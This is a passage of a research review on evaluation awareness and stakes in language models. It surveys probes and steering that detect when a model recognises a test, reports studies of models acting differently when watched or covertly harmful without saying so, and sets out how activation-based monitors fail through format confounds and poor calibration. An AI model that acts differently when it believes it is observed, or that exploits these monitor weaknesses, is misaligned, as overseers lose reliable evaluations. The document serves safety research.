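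A change in behaviour is also weak evidence of what the model has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on harmful requests, and they complied with 18.0% on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. These opposite claims had nearly the same effect, so the models may simply have become more careful when a prompt stressed that the answer mattered.

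### What the usual probe measures

Researchers usually build the probe from pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in framing, such as the 16 "real user" and "AI evaluator" pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The score is the projection of the activation at a prompt's last token onto the average difference in activations between the two framings. A higher score means that the activation is more like those for "real user" prompts. The score has no unit, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the model is undecided.

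The researchers tested the probe on six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using prompts from MASK, which tests honesty, and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model, while the AUROC for random directions stayed near 0.5.

Other layers did much worse. In several, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5. In Nemotron, the largest model, the last token carried a clear signal only in the earliest layers. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens revealed a signal in the middle layers too, but its sign depended on the test. The sign on MASK was the reverse of that on mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, so a monitor with a threshold set using those two would have tended to flag the real users on MASK.

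The direction probably doesn't come from topic or style, because each pair holds both fixed. But the MASK and WildChat prompts in the test data differ in topic, style and length, so a direction that happened to overlap with one of these differences could also reach 0.7.

### Prompts that look like tests

Layout is the best-documented confound. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. The usual way contrasts benchmark questions with real user requests of similar length. The balanced way adds test prompts in a conversational style and real requests rewritten as benchmark questions, so that layout no longer predicts the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

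| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to detect the layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

Balanced training shows that the activations contain information besides layout, but this may be where the text came from rather than its purpose. All the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe could have learned to recognise. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from safety tests as a test. The probes in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an early study of Llama-3.3-70B, consistently classified such prompts as tests, so two probes for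 "evaluation" can disagree on the prompts that matter most to safety.

Models make similar mistakes when researchers ask them directly whether a transcript comes from evaluation or deployment. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models this way. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, no model scored above 0.62, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.64 to 0.49, slightly below chance.

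The cues models use to recognize a test seem to change with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and explain why. Below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the explanations cited formatting or artificial details such as made-up names. In the largest models, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the explanations recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. An explanation may not match the computation behind an answer, so they also measured how much each token contributed to the answer. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

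### Uneven change with size and training

Larger models aren't always easier to probe. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested an earlier claim that evaluation awareness grows smoothly with size. The table gives the best layer's AUROC, how deep that layer is, and how often the model was right when asked whether a prompt was an evaluation:

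| Model | Probe AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.71 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.79 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |

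In Qwen the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers, while in Gemma it only falls. The probe's performance is also a poor predictor of the model's accuracy. In a third family, Llama 3.2, the 1B model had the highest AUROC of all (0.87) but answered at chance.

Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, which makes it available at earlier layers. At least one of these models, Qwen 2.5 14B, has a simpler explanation. It has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer, and Manek read activations before each layer's attention step. At that point, each activation depends only on its own token. The probe's score, averaged over the prompt, is therefore a weighted word count, which can separate the two kinds of prompt without any recognition of context.

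Instruction tuning matters more than model size in some comparisons. Across the models Nayan and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC for classifying transcripts by about 0.07, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family.

Heidari and colleagues followed two Olmo 3 models from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, through three stages of post-training. The base models already separated test prompts from real ones. The first stage of post-training improved the separation and changed the direction that separates them, and the later stages barely changed it further. Directions from the three post-training stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. A base model's training text includes many exam questions and conversations, so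 its direction could separate the two kinds of prompt without representing the model itself as the one being tested.

### Awareness that the model doesn't state

Developers have mostly measured evaluation awareness by looking for remarks about it in a model's reasoning, but these remarks can become rarer even as models get better at recognizing evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

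Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's scores with the models' remarks about being tested, prompt by prompt. They collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because it believes it is being evaluated). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The correlation between the probe's scores and GPT-5.4's was below 0.19 in every model and layer.

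That correlation is less weak than it looks, because if only 6% of scores are above zero, even a probe that ranked all of those above the rest would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.41. Comparing the probe with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was no higher than the best from a random direction. In the other two, it was only slightly higher (0.19 against 0.13 in Qwen3-32B, and 0.16 against 0.12 in Olmo3-7B).

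The judge's scores are also uncertain. When the researchers rescored the replies from 0 to 100 with looser instructions, the share of positive scores for the post-trained Olmo models rose from 2–6% to 57–67%. Most of the extra positives were replies that discussed an assigned role without mentioning a test. The new scores clustered at 0 and around 98, so the longer scale did little to grade the replies more finely.

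Steering towards "AI evaluator" made models mention evaluation more. It raised the average score on the 0 to 3 scale by at most about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly. At its strongest, the steering added a vector as long as an average activation. A vector built from the words "AI evaluator" might also make a model talk about evaluators without changing how it represents its situation.

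### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* replaces the single evaluation direction with two kinds of probe. Context probes detect the situation, and behaviour probes detect the model's choice of action. In a model trained to behave differently in tests, steering along one of the context directions made the model act more as it does in a test, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned testing. This suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't write about it.

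Stating awareness of being tested may still reinforce the change in behaviour, as the same work reported. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing such statements from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour, while inserting them reduced it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight models in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers, so the result may not hold for all models.

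Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to write type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often in tests. They resampled the reasoning until no remark about testing remained. The models still wrote type hints more often in tests than in real use, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Probes trained on prompts unrelated to coding still worked on these replies, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71.

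Donnelly and colleagues report less encouraging results. They used § as the label and tried to predict it from activations before the model wrote it. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets. A direction built from 16 "real user" and "AI evaluator" pairs, using the same method as Heidari and colleagues, scored 0.48 on WildChat. Two other methods, which translate activations into words, reached medians of 0.72 and 0.63. On one of the four datasets, no method was reliably better than chance.

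One likely reason for the difference is that a probe can tell test prompts from real ones without detecting which prompts the model itself treats as tests. Donnelly and colleagues also fitted their probes on the original model, and the extra training may have changed the relevant direction. The § symbol also doesn't mark every case where the model recognizes a test. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model commented on exam-like questions, but not where it commented on the intent behind a request.

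The 16-pair direction still worked for steering. Adding it raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. Successful steering doesn't validate a monitor that reads the same direction, because a direction can change a model's behaviour even if it barely predicts that behaviour.

### Descriptions of activations in words

Anthropic has tried to read unstated awareness of being tested without choosing a direction in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, with a higher reward for better reconstructions. The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80% of the variance. The descriptions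 often contain false details and are more reliable about general themes.

To measure Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being evaluated, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each reply and had a grader read the descriptions of those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated that it was aware. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations.

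The researchers then tried to change how likely the model was to treat a prompt as a test. Claude rewrote the prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. Measured evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it.

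One of these experiments comes close to testing whether a model represents being tested as a matter of degree. The researchers steered the model away from awareness on nine evaluations, increasing the strength in steps from 0 to −0.1. Six evaluations had almost no measured awareness even without steering. On the other three, the share of transcripts counted as aware fell steadily. But each transcript counts only as aware or not, so the steady fall could mean that each activation moves gradually or that more and more transcripts switch from one state to the other.

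Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure isn't calibrated. The share of transcripts it counts as aware depends on how many tokens are read. If each token's description independently had a 1% chance of mentioning an evaluation, reading 50 tokens would count 39% of transcripts as aware, and reading 100 would count 63%, with no change in the model. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long reply.

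Anthropic also uses steering in its pre-release audits. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a report published with the model, describes inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness during tests of deception, sycophancy and other behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company used separate vectors for awareness of tests and sensitivity to monitoring, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of that model's card. Inhibiting them made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without steering. According to the same summary, measurements of activations detected awareness of testing in about 29% of audit scenarios.

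### A continuous score from two extremes

Nearly all of these studies compare prompts that are clearly tests with prompts that clearly aren't. Most probes for stakes have the same limitation. The scores are continuous, but this doesn't show that the model represents degrees between the two, because any projection of an activation is continuous.

Suppose a model has only two states, "test" and "not a test", and other features add random noise to the probe's score. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.7 means that the standard deviation within each group is about 1.35 times the distance between the group averages. A plot of all the scores would then show a single hump with many values in the middle, which would look like a graded belief even though the model has only two states.

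Calibration doesn't solve this. A developer could convert scores into probabilities, so that 60% of the prompts with a reading of 0.6 really are tests. The reading would then reflect the developer's uncertainty about whether a prompt is a test, while the model might be certain in every case.

*Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* uses the model's output probabilities to estimate how likely it is to write a sentence that mentions being evaluated. This gives a graded measure that is more sensitive than waiting for such a sentence. But it may not match the model's confidence that it is being tested, because a model could be sure of this and still be unlikely to mention it.

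### An experiment with stated odds

A direct test would vary the chance of observation that the model is told. It could adapt the system prompts that Donnelly and colleagues used, which state that the interaction is or isn't an evaluation. The new prompts could say that a random draw decides whether a reviewer reads each conversation, and that the chance for this one is 0, 1, 25, 50, 75, 99 or 100%. The task would stay the same.

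Researchers would first fit a direction using only the 0% and 100% prompts, as in existing probes, and set its scale so that those two read 0 and 100. The readings in between would then help to separate several possibilities:

| Stated chance | Graded belief on a line | Two states, switching at half | Any chance counts as observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 25 | 0 | 100 |
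| 50% | 50 | 0 or 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the activations lay along a curve, the readings would be unevenly spaced and the middle activations would fall to one side of the line. The researchers would need to plot individual activations, because an even mixture of 0s and 100s also averages 50.

The main risk is that the probe tracks the number in the prompt instead of the model's belief about being reviewed. Reversing the wording helps to check this. "A 25% chance that a reviewer reads this" and "a 75% chance that nobody reads this" describe the same odds with different numbers, so the probe should give the same reading for both. In prompts about rain, the reading should not change with the stated chance. A second set of prompts could vary the chance that the conversation is a test while keeping the chance of review fixed,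 which would show whether the model represents the two separately.

The next step is to measure behaviour at each level of the stated odds. The model that writes § is useful for this because its rate of writing § on HarmBench ranges from 0% when the prompt rules out an evaluation to 94% when the prompt announces one. For that model, the prompt should state the odds of an evaluation. In ordinary models, researchers could count how often the model carries out the checks a user asked for before reporting that a task is finished. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 50% takes about 385 replies per level, so the experiment needs thousands of replies but no new methods.

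If behaviour changes with the stated odds, steering can test whether the activations are responsible. If they are, moving an activation from its 0% position to its 50% position at an early layer, before most of the processing, should produce the behaviour seen at a stated 50%. If it produces the behaviour seen at 0% or 100%, the model probably doesn't use the intermediate position as an intermediate belief.

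A model may also represent the stated odds without adopting them as its own estimate. To check, researchers could apply the direction found with stated odds to prompts that give no odds but differ in realism, such as successive rewrites of the same test. If the readings vary with realism, the direction probably tracks more than the wording of the system prompt.

The model's behaviour might not change at all. That would be the best result for safety, since the model would be acting the same whether or not anyone is watching. But it would not show whether the model represents the odds of being watched, and a monitor that read those odds could not use them to predict changes in behaviour.

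## How models represent stakes and risk

"Risk" can refer to three different quantities. Stakes are the size of the possible consequences. Risk in the narrow sense is how uncertain the outcome is, based on how likely each result is and how far apart the results are. Risk appetite is how willing a model is to accept that uncertainty. A certain loss of $10 million has high stakes and no risk. A coin flip for $1 has an uncertain outcome but low stakes. Whether a model prefers the flip to a sure 40 cents depends on its risk appetite.

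Stakes and risk are properties of a situation, while risk appetite is a property of the model. A deadline in the prompt differs from the model's own time preference in the same way. Researchers have built probes for stakes and steered models' risk appetite, but they have hardly studied risk in the narrow sense. The closest evidence comes from Sarfati and colleagues' work with number series, in which the mean and the spread followed separate curves.

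### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if a model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. The word "could" makes this definition partly about risk, since a remote chance of disaster and a likely moderate loss might both qualify.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data, which contains about 8,000 messages. It began with pairs of situations that involve similar people and subjects. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in these situations might send, in four languages and with varied tone, length and style.

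In early versions of the dataset, single words revealed the label, so the researchers removed the messages where such words dominated. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, using words such as "crisis" and "minor". It did far worse than the probe on other data, so the probe must use more than vocabulary.

The main probes read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a layer the researchers chose by cross-validation on the training data. They tested the probes on six other datasets: conversations with harmful requests, simulated tool use, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o also labelled these datasets, so the results measure how well the probes agree with GPT-4o's labels of stakes.

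### From token scores to a conversation score

A probe can score every token, but a monitor needs one score for the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling. In the table, sᵢ is the score of token i, and the example is a four-token text with scores of 0, 10, 0 and 0:

| Method | Conversation score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all sᵢ | 2.5 |
| Last token | Score of the last token | 0 |
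| Maximum | Highest sᵢ | 10 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over a run of tokens (40 in the study, 2 in the example) | 5 |
| Softmax | Σ wᵢsᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/5) | 7.1 |
| Attention | Σ wᵢsᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q·aᵢ) | Depends on q |

In the last row, aᵢ is the token's activation and q is a second learned direction that determines how much each token counts. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. The researchers attribute this to the fact that stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

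Pooling also affects how well a score measures the size of the stakes. With mean pooling, a dangerous sentence counts for less when more harmless text surrounds it. The attention probe had a similar weakness, and scored a request for instructions on harassing people lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. In a message about a signal jammer, the probe gave most weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes. Two messages with equal stakes can therefore get different scores because of their length or wording.

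### Passing uncertain cases to a larger monitor

The attention probe's average AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and 0.916 on the six test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. But the probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it needs about a millionth of the compute of a monitor with 8 billion parameters.

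McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose a monitor with two stages. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model then scores the k% whose probe scores are closest to the median. The final score for those conversations is the average of the probe's score and the language model's. With 1,000 conversations and k = 40, the language model would check roughly those ranked 301 to 700 by probe score. When the second stage was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as using that model alone on all of them.

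The researchers used the median score instead of 0.5 because the probe is poorly calibrated and tends to underestimate stakes. The median is a sensible choice on their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, nearly all those around the median would be low-stakes. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this selection rule for deployment, where the probe would be used to flag high-stakes conversations for further checks. Later work on deployed monitors, such as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), cites their probe as a precedent.

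### The missing middle of the scale

McKenzie and colleagues removed every message that GPT-4o rated 4 to 7 out of 10, so they neither trained nor tested the probe on moderate stakes. One removed message is an argument for admitting an error to protect a group's integrity. Companies probably get many messages like this, and a graded monitor would have to score them.

The gap also affects the two-stage design, which treats a middling score as a sign of uncertainty. A message might also get a middling score because its stakes are moderate. The tests couldn't reveal this problem because they contained no messages with moderate stakes.

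Labels for the middle of the scale would be noisy. When the researchers rated 20 examples from each test set, two raters differed by 1.7 points on average and agreed on "high" or "low" 78% of the time. GPT-4o's ratings differed from theirs by 1.6 points. With errors of this size, a single rating can't reliably distinguish a 5 from a 6, so a graded probe would need several ratings per message, averaged.

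Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing intermediate values in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging activations over stories about each one. They then used prompts in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. According to a summary by Anthropic, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

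Since only the number changes, alarming words can't explain the result. But the directions represent emotions rather than stakes, and a model could represent fear without representing how much harm is possible. A gently curved representation could also produce a steady rise along one direction.

### Steering a model's judgement of stakes

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused the stakes data with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test whether the direction affects the model. A steering strength of 1 moved the average low-stakes activation exactly to the average high-stakes one. They asked the model whether a low-stakes conversation was high-stakes and measured how far steering moved its answer, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the full gap between its answers for low-stakes and high-stakes conversations.

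On real conversations with harmful requests, strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 moved the answer by 0.23, 0.72 and 1.34, so half a step had only about a third of the effect of a full step. This is one of the few measurements from the middle of the scale, but it isn't evidence of separate states, because the threshold in a yes-or-no answer could produce the same pattern.

The same steering barely changed what the model wrote in those conversations. Another model rated how strongly the replies reflected high stakes, and the average rose from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. On synthetic messages like those in the training data, it rose from 4.1 to 7.5. Bajwa and Poesio averaged only 24 replies at each setting, but the results suggest that a direction can change how a model judges stakes without much changing how it responds to them.

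Steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, well before layer 20, where a probe detected stakes best. The best probe had an AUROC of only 0.77 on these conversations, compared with 0.95 for the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### Caution rises with the sum

Behavioural tests do cover intermediate stakes. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with an equal chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value. By varying the sure amount, they found the point at which a model is indifferent, called the certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the share of the expected value that the model would give up for certainty:

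risk premium = (expected value − certainty equivalent) / expected value

They raised the expected value in steps from $10 to $10 million. The approximate premiums at the two ends were:

| Model | $10 | $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Near 0% | Near 0% |

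For the largest sums, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The risk premiums of all four frontier models rose with the sum, while those of the two smaller open models stayed within 4% of zero at every sum.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may have learned this pattern from human behaviour, or that safety training may have made them more cautious when more is at stake. They also point out that their method can't separate dislike of risk from the falling value of extra money. For someone with $1 million in savings who values every doubling of their wealth equally, the risk premium would be practically zero for the $10 gamble, 6% at $1 million and 12% at $10 million. Valuing money this way could explain much of the rise without any special response to high stakes, but it can't explain Sonnet's 24%, because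 the premium it produces never exceeds 13.4%.

Small gambles may not measure risk appetite. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and found that they often treat gambles over a few dollars as mathematics problems and choose the option with the higher expected value. Differences between models appeared only with prizes of about $1,000 or more. Part of the rise that Mikaelson and colleagues measured could therefore come from models switching from calculation to judgement.

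Fish and colleagues also had the models advise people on real dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. Among the 29 models that answered coherently enough, scores on a questionnaire about risk predicted how risky the advice was, but scores on the gambles didn't. Most Anthropic models scored as relatively willing to take risks on the questionnaire but were relatively cautious with large gambles.

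Risk appetite also depends on who bears the outcome. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with an expected value of 10 tokens of an invented currency, Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person. A monitor that reported risk appetite as a single number would miss these differences.

### Directions for taking risks

In an earlier study, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used graded preferences to find a direction for risk appetite. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100, estimated how strongly it preferred each gamble, and fitted a linear regression from its activations to those estimates. Steering along the resulting direction made the model more or less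 willing to gamble, while steering along the difference between words for risk and words for safety had little effect. The data covered the middle of the scale, but the linear fit couldn't show whether the representation is curved.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of building such directions in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and loses if they go too far. They measured self-report with a personality test and a questionnaire about risk. The table gives the median effects, in multiples of the standard deviation for random directions. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5:

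| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Only the instructions affected both behaviour and self-report. Much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed directions for these and other surface cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. Directions from the model's own choices had a powerful effect, but only 7% of it carried over to the other game.

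The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. The researchers could make a model report more appetite for risk while taking less risk, or the reverse, by combining one direction of each kind with opposite signs. This worked in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

These results may not contradict the finding that questionnaires predict advice, because the two studies measured different things. Fish and colleagues compared many unmodified models, while Kocielnik and colleagues changed the activations of individual models. Written advice may also be closer to self-description than a card game is. A questionnaire might therefore help a developer choose between models, but it wouldn't reliably reveal a change in one model's behaviour.

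### A readable variable that didn't control the wagers

When someone's shares fall, they have a paper loss until they sell, which makes the loss realised. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a realised one. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B that separated prompts about paper outcomes from prompts about realised ones, including new prompts written by another model.

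Prompts with higher readings on this direction also led to wagers that were 84 Swiss francs larger per standard deviation, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. But after the researchers controlled for prompt features such as subject and the amounts involved, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. A developer who checked only the first correlation could easily have concluded that the probe predicted risk-taking.

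Steering had no reliable effect either. The median change in both the wager and the model's choice of risk level was zero at every steering strength, and the average wager rose slightly in both directions.

This doesn't prove that the model ignores the variable. When the researchers asked the model directly whether an outcome was realised, strong steering raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14% to 20%, so the intervention may have been weak. They also steered only at layer 18 and the last token. Bajwa and Poesio's best layers for steering were much earlier than their best layer for reading, so an earlier layer might have worked better. The variable has only two values, so the experiment didn't test intermediate ones.

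### Separating size from chance

One direction can separate trivial stakes from serious ones, but no one has shown whether moderate stakes lie between them on a line, on a curve or in separate clusters. Evidence from small models suggests that risk appetite has no single general direction, because directions found in one game barely work in another. Almost no one has studied the shape of models' representations of risk in the narrow sense, except for number series.

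The most useful missing measurement would be cheap. McKenzie and colleagues already had ratings for the messages they removed, so researchers could run the existing probe on messages rated 4 to 7 and plot their activations. Treating the ratings as ordered levels, as *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* did for four grades of medical evidence, would also give a graded score. That study multiplied each grade by its predicted probability and added up the results:

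expected grade = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄

A monitor should keep the probability of each grade as well as the expected grade. A claim whose probability is split evenly between grades 1 and 4 has the same expected grade, 2.5, as one split evenly between grades 2 and 3, but its grade is much more uncertain.

To separate stakes from risk, the prompts would have to vary the size of the harm and its probability independently. For example, one prompt could describe a mistake that is certain to injure one person, and another could describe a mistake with a 1% chance of injuring 100 people. The expected number of injuries is one in both cases. A probe for the size of the harm should score the second prompt higher, a probe for its probability should score the first higher, and a probe for expected harm should score them equally.

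Researchers could then use the risk premium to test whether the model uses its representation of stakes. They would offer the model a $10 gamble, steer its activations towards those for larger sums, and check whether the premium rises gradually to the level the model shows for those sums. The model would need to have accessible weights and become more cautious as the stakes grow. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick are unsuitable because their risk premiums hardly change with the sum.

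## Building a monitor that reads a graded value

Suppose a developer wants a monitor that rates the stakes of each conversation from 0 to 10 and raises an alarm when they are high. After the developer chooses a layer and the tokens to read, the monitor has to turn each activation into a number and combine the numbers across the conversation. The developer also has to decide how high the combined number must be to trigger an alarm.

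### Three readings of one activation

In the earlier half-circle example, 0 is at (1, 0), 5 is at (0, 1) and 10 is at (−1, 0). A message produces an activation at (−0.6, 0.5), slightly inside the curve.

The simplest readout is the position along a direction. The best straight-line prediction uses only the first coordinate, x:

5 − 4.05x = 5 + 4.05 × 0.6 = 7.4

Another readout finds the nearest point on the curve. The activation is 140 degrees from 0, measured around the centre, and each unit of the scale covers 18 degrees, so the reading is 140/18, or 7.8. The activation's distance from the centre is √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.78, so it is 0.22 from the curve.

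A developer can also use a separate probe for each whole number v from 0 to 10. Each probe scores how well the activation lines up with the point for v, and a softmax turns the eleven scores into probabilities:

s_v = 20(x cos 18v° + y sin 18v°)

p_v = exp(s_v) / (sum of exp(s) over all eleven values)

The factor of 20 is right if activations scatter around each point with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in each direction. For this message, 7 gets a probability of 31%, 8 gets 47% and 9 gets 16%. The probability-weighted average is 7.8.

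The next table adds a much weaker activation at (−0.1, 0.1):

| Readout | (−0.6, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.1) | Additional output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position along a direction | 7.4 | 5.4 | None |
| Probes for successive values | 7.8 | 7.2 | A probability for each value |
| Nearest point on the curve | 7.8 | 7.5 | Distance from the curve (0.22 and 0.86) |

The weak activation has a length of only 0.14, so it gives little support for either 5.4 or 7.5. A little noise could move it to (0, 0.1), where the nearest point on the curve is 5, or to (−0.1, −0.1), where the nearest point is the end of the curve, 10. The straight-line reading stays between 5.0 and 5.4, but that looks like a moderate value even though the activation shows hardly any sign of a value.

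The probabilities also reveal the problem here, since no value gets more than 21%. But they always add up to 100%, so they can't show that an activation fits none of the values. At (−1.8, 1.5), far outside the curve, the probability of 8 rises to 77%, but the distance from the curve is 1.34, so the developer would have a warning that the reading is unreliable.

To decide what distance is too large, a developer should measure individual activations instead of averages. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that averages can lie close to a line even if individual tokens don't. Another check, which doesn't need a curve, is to take the average distance to the k nearest training activations. *DAVIS* (2026) describes this as one of the methods for flagging inputs unlike a classifier's training data.

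All three readouts take little compute. Eleven probes take only about 45,000 multiplications per token in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about eight billion for the model itself. The main requirement for a curved readout is the labelled examples needed to fit it.

### Probes for successive values

Using a family of probes for one quantity is called linear field probing. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, introduced it for quantities that are spread over a range or a space. A linear field probe has a separate list of weights Ψ(z) for every value z, and the score for that value is

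f(h, z) = h · Ψ(z)

where h is the activation. As z changes, the weights trace a curve of their own. Yocum and colleagues prove that the shape of this curve determines which functions of the value a linear readout can produce.

Sarfati and colleagues trained their nine probes for the number series as a single softmax classifier at each layer. On test data, accuracy rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last, compared with 11% for random guessing. Probes for neighbouring means had similar weights, and the similarity fell smoothly as the means got further apart.

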